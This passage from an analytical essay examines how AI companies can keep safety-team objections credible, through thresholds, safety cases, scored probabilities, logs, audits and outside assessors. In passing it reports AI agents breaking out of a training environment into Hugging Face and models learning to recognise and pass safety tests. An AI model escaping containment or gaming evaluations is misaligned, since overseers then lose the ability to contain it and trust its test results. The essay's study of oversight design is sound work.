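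A specialist's objection is also easier to act on. An executive can check the gap in the network filter or the excessive persistence of GPT-6.1 Astra, ask for a repair and see whether it worked. The employees in Mills's report did not all want the same thing. Keeping a model inside the company would satisfy some of them, but not those who think training it is already too dangerous.

### The objections nobody counts

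No AI company appears to publish how often its safety team objects or how often leadership overrules it. For example, the public cannot see how many of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations OpenAI's leadership has rejected. It is unclear whether signal dilution, in which objections become so routine that they stop carrying information, contributed to any of the episodes in this section.

Publicity also distorts the record. Suppose executives override every objection and the public hears of an override only when serious harm follows. In the earlier example, the public would hear of 80 overrides if the company had the selective team and 100 if it had the routine objector. Either team would have been right in every case the public heard about. The public would not learn that the selective team had also objected to 190 safe launches and the routine objector to 1,805.

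The GPT-4o case became public after the update had failed. If users had liked the update, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention that some testers had found it slightly off. Companies also choose which accepted objections to announce, and a delay like GPT-6.1 Astra's reflects well on them. Launches that everyone approved without argument rarely attract attention, although they are the best evidence that a safety team does not oppose everything.

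Even one published figure would help. The number of dangerous launches that draw an objection cannot exceed the number of dangerous launches, so

P(dangerous, given an objection) ≤ base rate ÷ share of launches that draw an objection

If 5% of launches are dangerous and a team objects to 95% of all launches, an objection can raise the probability of danger to at most 5.3%, however skilled the team is. If it objects to 13.5%, the maximum is 37%. A very high objection rate would be strong evidence of dilution unless most launches really were dangerous, but a low rate does not prove that the objections are informative, since a team could choose 13.5% of launches at random. OpenAI has committed to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so it probably already has the records needed to calculate the group's objection rate.

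## Designs that keep warnings credible

If a company tells its safety team to object less often, the team might drop objections more or less at random, which would make its approvals less reliable and its remaining objections no more informative. Other designs change what an objection must contain, what the team gives up by making it, or who checks it afterwards. AI companies already use several of these, though there seems to be no study of whether executives learn more from their safety teams as a result.

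### Tests and thresholds agreed in advance

If a safety team and its managers agree before testing that a certain score will delay a launch, the team can object by reporting the test result. The executive doesn't have to wonder whether the reviewer is an alarmist, and the team can't raise its standards for a launch it dislikes. By Morris's reasoning, an honest reviewer also has less to fear from speaking up, because anyone can check the score.

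Two cases at OpenAI support this, though weakly. In April 2025 the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had no rule to cite, and the company launched it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training on early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, before it had confirmed the rating. But OpenAI's agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the pause.

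A company can rewrite a threshold when a model reaches it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That may well be true, and the new rules could turn out stricter, but outsiders can't easily tell at first whether a company has improved a rule or loosened it to let a model through. A company could reduce suspicion by holding the model that prompted the revision to whichever version is stricter.

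Vague wording can make a threshold unclear even if nobody changes it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the public evidence, Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

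Measurement error adds to the difficulty. If a team estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 37% chance that the true figure was above the threshold of 2. "Not met" would be the more likely answer, but an executive who heard only that would not know how close the call was, so the team should report the estimate as well.

Dangerous models can also learn to pass safety tests. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, reports that the training guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 require staff to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. If tests fail 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the same rates as the selective team, and half of the dangerous models that used to fail learn to pass, the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 3.4%. The failure rate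 would fall slightly, so nobody would see a warning sign.

### Safety cases

With a safety case, the developer has to argue that a step is safe and can't take it until reviewers accept the argument. A reviewer can then object to a particular claim, such as that a test environment has no route to the internet. An executive can have that claim checked within days, which is rarely possible with a general judgement that a model is too dangerous. The argument also applies only to "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so a case for keeping a model in a sealed laboratory doesn't cover selling it.

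In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. It wants each case to cover the model's training, the environment that contains it and live monitoring. As 卜 reports, a colleague then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and sets this out in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

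Suppose any one of three leaders can stop a training run, and each, judging independently, would stop 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. Together they would stop 99% of the dangerous runs and 27% of the safe ones. In practice all three read the same document, so if it leaves out a danger, they will probably all miss it.

Some of the safeguards OpenAI described in November are easy to check. The company trains models in an environment without an internet connection and has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor could give the order and time the response. Reviewers have no comparable test for whether training has given a model hidden aims, so they will have to judge that part of a case largely on trust.

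OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that safety cases work at an AI company. An agent reached the internet, which disproved an assumption in the safety case for that run, so staff did not have to persuade anyone that the model itself was dangerous. But OpenAI might have stopped the run after such a breach even without a safety case.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave called for much shorter safety cases, written by people who know the equipment, and wanted to rename them "risk cases"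 so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

AI companies could easily repeat this mistake, especially if staff write the safety case after managers have already booked the computers for a run. Reviewers who accept every case provide no more information than reviewers who object to every launch. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution if the colleague who writes it has enough time and access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments might use safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. That would bring in more critical readers, but companies might then write mainly for the regulator.

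### Probabilities scored afterwards

A safety team could state the probability that a launch is dangerous and accept a score once the truth is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each forecast, it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the launch was dangerous and 0 if it was safe. The team's score is the average over all launches, and lower is better.

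The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If a team believes the danger is 5% and says so, its expected score is 0.0475. If it says 30% to get more attention, its expected score rises to 0.11. A misstatement adds the square of the difference between the stated and believed probabilities, here 0.25² or 0.0625.

In the example with 2,000 launches, a team that said "5%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless, and would score 0.0475 (lower is better). The selective team, stating 29.6% when it objects and 1.2% when it approves, would score 0.038, a fifth lower. The routine objector would score 0.106 if it stated 30% with every objection and 0% with every approval. Its managers could then see from the score that it was doing worse than if it had said "5%" each time.

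Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, have become good at estimating probabilities. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained about that often. The icy-roads experiment suggests that probabilities also help listeners, since students made better decisions when they saw the probability along with the advice.

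The main obstacle to scoring warnings is that when the company heeds one by delaying a launch and fixing the model, nobody finds out what the original version would have done. Counting every heeded warning as a false alarm would be worse than not scoring at all, because the team could get the best score by stating a zero probability of harm whenever it expected managers to listen.

That leaves the warnings that managers overrode, which are not a fair sample. Suppose managers heed the better-supported half of the selective team's 270 objections, and that half includes 60 of the 80 dangerous launches. Of the 135 objections they override, 20 concern dangerous launches, or 15%. A scorer who looked only at those would conclude that the team had stated twice the real risk, although its 30% was right on average across all 270.

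Companies can partly get round this in several ways:

- The team can forecast things that will become known whether or not the launch goes ahead, for example a 70% chance that outside testers will get past a safeguard within two weeks.
- The company can keep a copy of the unrepaired model in a sealed environment and use the delay to see whether the predicted failure occurs.
- For minor, reversible matters, the company can override one objection in ten at random and count each result ten times, which removes the bias in the sample.
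- A panel that doesn't know what managers decided can judge later whether the evidence at the time supported the stated probability.

None of these works well for a catastrophe. Deliberately testing a warning of mass casualties would be indefensible, and rare events produce few results. Even if every outcome became known, the selective team would need about 325 launches, or 16 years at 20 launches a year, before its lead over a constant "5%" reached two standard errors. The Brier score also barely penalizes small errors at low probabilities. A team that says 1% when it believes 3% worsens its expected score by only 0.0004, but if the harm would be 50 times as bad as a delay, launching makes sense at 1% but not at 3%.

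### A limit on strong objections

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that limiting how often people can claim to feel strongly can make them more honest. Someone asked about a single decision has an incentive to exaggerate how strongly they feel. If they face many similar decisions and may claim to feel strongly only as often as the known pattern of their preferences predicts, each exaggeration uses up a claim they'll want for another decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those of full honesty. In a laboratory voting game, Engelmann and Grimm (2012) found that the method captured most of the available gain.

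A safety team might be limited to three strong objections in a year of 20 launches, slightly more than the selective team's average of 2.7. An executive would know that each objection concerned a launch the team ranked among the three worst. Whether the limit is safe depends on how many launches are dangerous.

Assume the team recognises every dangerous launch, knows the whole year's launches in advance, and uses its objections only on dangerous ones. Managers act on every strong objection and launch everything else. Each delay counts as a loss of one unit.

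| Base rate | Years with more than 3 dangerous launches | Dangerous launches per year beyond the limit | Yearly loss if harm is 10 units | Yearly loss if harm is 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 59% | 1.3 | 15.6 | 67 |

Delaying all 20 launches would lose 20 units in every case. At a base rate of 5%, the quota loses far less. At 20%, it loses slightly less if the harm is 10 units, the same if the harm is about 13, and more than three times as much if the harm is 50. These figures overstate the quota's benefit because they assume the team recognises every danger, which no real team does.

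Real teams also have to decide on each launch without knowing what comes next. With one objection left, ten launches to go and a base rate of 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of those ten will be dangerous, so a team may save its last objection and let a dangerous launch through now. In a quiet year, it may instead use up leftover objections in December. Product managers could exploit the limit by holding back a risky launch until the reviewers had used all three objections.

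Jackson and Sonnenschein's method assumes that the company knows how often strong objections are warranted and that the decisions are independent. A quota is unsafe when that rate is high, unknown or rising, when a single missed danger could be catastrophic, or when several launches share a fault, as models built on the same system might. At least one of these conditions probably holds for the most capable AI models.

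Requiring extra effort to object is less dangerous than setting a fixed limit on objections. Like a reporting fee for banks, it discourages needless objections without forbidding necessary ones. The fourth strong objection of the year might require the head of safety to present the evidence in person, or the team's own engineers to help with the repair. This burden should be small compared with the consequences the reviewer would face for missing a danger, or it will mostly deter people with good reasons to object.

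### A log with written replies

A company can't tell whether its safety team objects too often unless someone keeps count. A useful log would record every review, including approvals, with the team's reasons, the decision and the decision-maker's reply. The reply helps show why the decision-maker overrode an objection. An executive who writes that a month's delay would cost too much has accepted the warning but decided to proceed, while one who writes that the test doesn't measure real danger has disagreed with it. An executive who can't say what the objection was has probably stopped reading the team's objections.

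Incomplete counts of objections can mislead. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, testified in the trial of Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. How informative those requests were also depends on how many models the committee had reviewed. If 5% of the models were dangerous, a request could raise the probability of danger to at most 50% if the committee had reviewed 20 models, but to at most 10% if it had reviewed four. Kolter also said that the committee had many times asked for information or more data before a final review, and a log of only formal objections would omit those requests.

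The duty to reply needs enforcement, since Israel's intelligence researchers ignored their duty to reply over Egypt in 2010. OpenAI has a stronger rule for automated warnings. Training reportedly pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning they catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. Such monitors usually raise more false alarms, and staff who see many of them may learn to acknowledge each one just to keep the run going. Every alert in the log would then have a reply, even if nobody had investigated it. Auditors could detect this by planting a few realistic test alerts and checking whether anyone investigates.

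A log can also encourage safety teams to object only for the record, much as banks file defensive reports. Executives who expect a court to read the log may send bland replies or settle matters by phone. Requiring the team to state a probability with each objection would discourage defensive objections, because needless ones would eventually worsen the team's score.

### Reviewers who hold their own views

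In Nemeth's experiments, people thought harder about dissent when nobody had assigned it. A company might therefore choose reviewers who already have views on a question and let them report what they think. For OpenAI's dissent report, a colleague is assigned to look for holes but also has to assess the risk independently. Readers should pay more attention to that assessment, because it could turn out to be reassuring.

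Using reviewers who lean in different directions helps keep warnings credible. Suppose 5% of launches are dangerous. A sceptic objects to 98% of the dangerous launches and 60% of the safe ones, while an optimist objects to 50% of the dangerous launches and 2% of the safe ones.

| Reviewer | Probability of danger after an objection | Probability of danger after an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 7.9% | 0.3% |
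| Optimist | 57% | 2.6% |

An executive who will delay only when the risk is above 10% should act on the optimist's objections and can ignore the sceptic's. If the threshold is 2%, the sceptic's approval becomes the useful signal, and neither the sceptic's objection nor the optimist's approval changes the decision by itself. A company that doesn't know which threshold is right has reason to employ both an optimist and a sceptic.

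The design fails if managers choose people whose general views decide every case in advance, whether they think no powerful model is safe or find all fears about safety absurd. Managers may also pick mild sceptics who look independent but rarely cause trouble.

Reviewers also need protection from the kind of fear that the three dismissed researchers described at OpenAI. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that only a board committee can remove a reviewer. Anonymity protects people too, but in the experiments on AI-relayed objections, it made listeners take dissent less seriously. Strong protection also shelters reviewers who are careless or object to everything.

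A company can also protect reviewers by making other people share the blame for accidents. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this counts in performance reviews. Because delays also hurt this leader, they have less reason than a bank's compliance officer to report everything, but more reason than a safety reviewer to play a problem down.

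### Internal audit

Someone other than the executive has to check whether a safety team's objections are sound. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent group for this kind of work, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. Schuett adapts a scheme from banking and other industries in which the people who build products manage the risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal audit tells the board whether the arrangement works. A safety team belongs to the second group.

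Auditors can help make objections informative again because they can examine launches that nobody objected to. They could find that a team objects to everything, or that managers reject its best-supported objections. Schuett also sees auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would give a frightened reviewer a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive.

Schuett cites studies in other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to have auditors. None of the evidence comes from AI companies. Stelling and colleagues found that these companies' published frameworks often leave out internal audit.

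Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Missed dangers are especially hard to find. If auditors re-examined 50 of the selective team's approved launches and made no mistakes, they would still have a 56% chance of finding nothing wrong, because so few of those launches are dangerous. A clean audit is therefore poor evidence that a safety team misses little. Auditors can learn more by checking how the team reached its approvals.

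### Outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company for a career and can publish findings. METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that outside assessment can improve on a company's own account of its risks.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than double. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

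An assessor that accepts some claims and disputes others is easier to believe than one that always disagrees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The candour of the private report also suggests that Anthropic's staff had described the uncertainty fairly well, and that much of that uncertainty did not reach the public.

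Readers still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR was at least allowed to disclose this. It had weaker terms for an October review of a different risk, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic had the right to veto entirely. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. But if a company can suppress critical reviews in secret, a favourable review gives the public very little information, because every review that appears will be favourable.

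OpenAI signed up four embedded assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that study how models work and behave, Goodfire and Transluce. They work with more access than outsiders normally get, but under restrictions:

- **Access.** Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can see their raw reasoning and the company's safety case documents, and OpenAI decides whether it gets anything more, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
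- **Staff and pay.** OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment.
- **Publication.** OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings.
- **Conversations.** Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

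In September Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could deter an employee whose objection managers had ignored from contacting Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

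According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and its right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the deal. Apollo has already used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in early December. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

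Outside assessors may come to depend on the company in other ways. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and an assessor who wants to be invited back, like a mechanic who wants repeat customers, has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help if they are strict enough.

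Good access would still achieve little if nobody had to respond to the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Decision-makers would find a disproved claim harder to ignore than a general concern, particularly if the company's safety case depended on that claim.

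### Matching the design to the team's power

Thresholds and safety cases suit a team that can veto a step or withhold approval. In the banking model, the trader proposed safer assets only because the risk manager was more likely to approve them. Product teams have the same incentive if they know in advance what the safety team will approve. Without such a rule, a veto looks arbitrary, and executives have a good reason to take that power away.

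Stated probabilities and written replies are more useful when a safety team advises than when it holds a veto. An executive can weigh a 15% risk against the drawbacks of a delay, but a team with a veto can only approve or block the launch. Reviewers chosen for their views should usually advise too, since the sceptic in the example would block 60% of safe launches if given a veto. Quotas on strong objections are tolerable only for advisers, who can still show the executive a bad test result after using up their quota. A team limited to three vetoes a year would have to let a fourth dangerous launch through.

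Internal auditors should not have a veto, because they would then be auditing their own decisions. They and outside assessors need access to someone who has one. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar separation for internal deployment, with one team and one board to supervise decisions and enforce the company's policies.

Quotas and prices reduce over-warning but lead to more missed dangers. A threshold that only an extremely dangerous model would reach has the same effect, as does any scoring system that counts heeded warnings as false alarms. Safety cases with several vetoes stop more dangerous steps but also more safe ones, and protecting reviewers from retaliation probably does too. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error because they give the team more evidence, and honest probabilities and audits help managers use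 the evidence the team already has. A company that doesn't know whether 5% or 20% of its launches are dangerous should try these first, because a quota that is nearly harmless if 5% are dangerous would leave more than one dangerous launch a year without a strong objection if 20% are.
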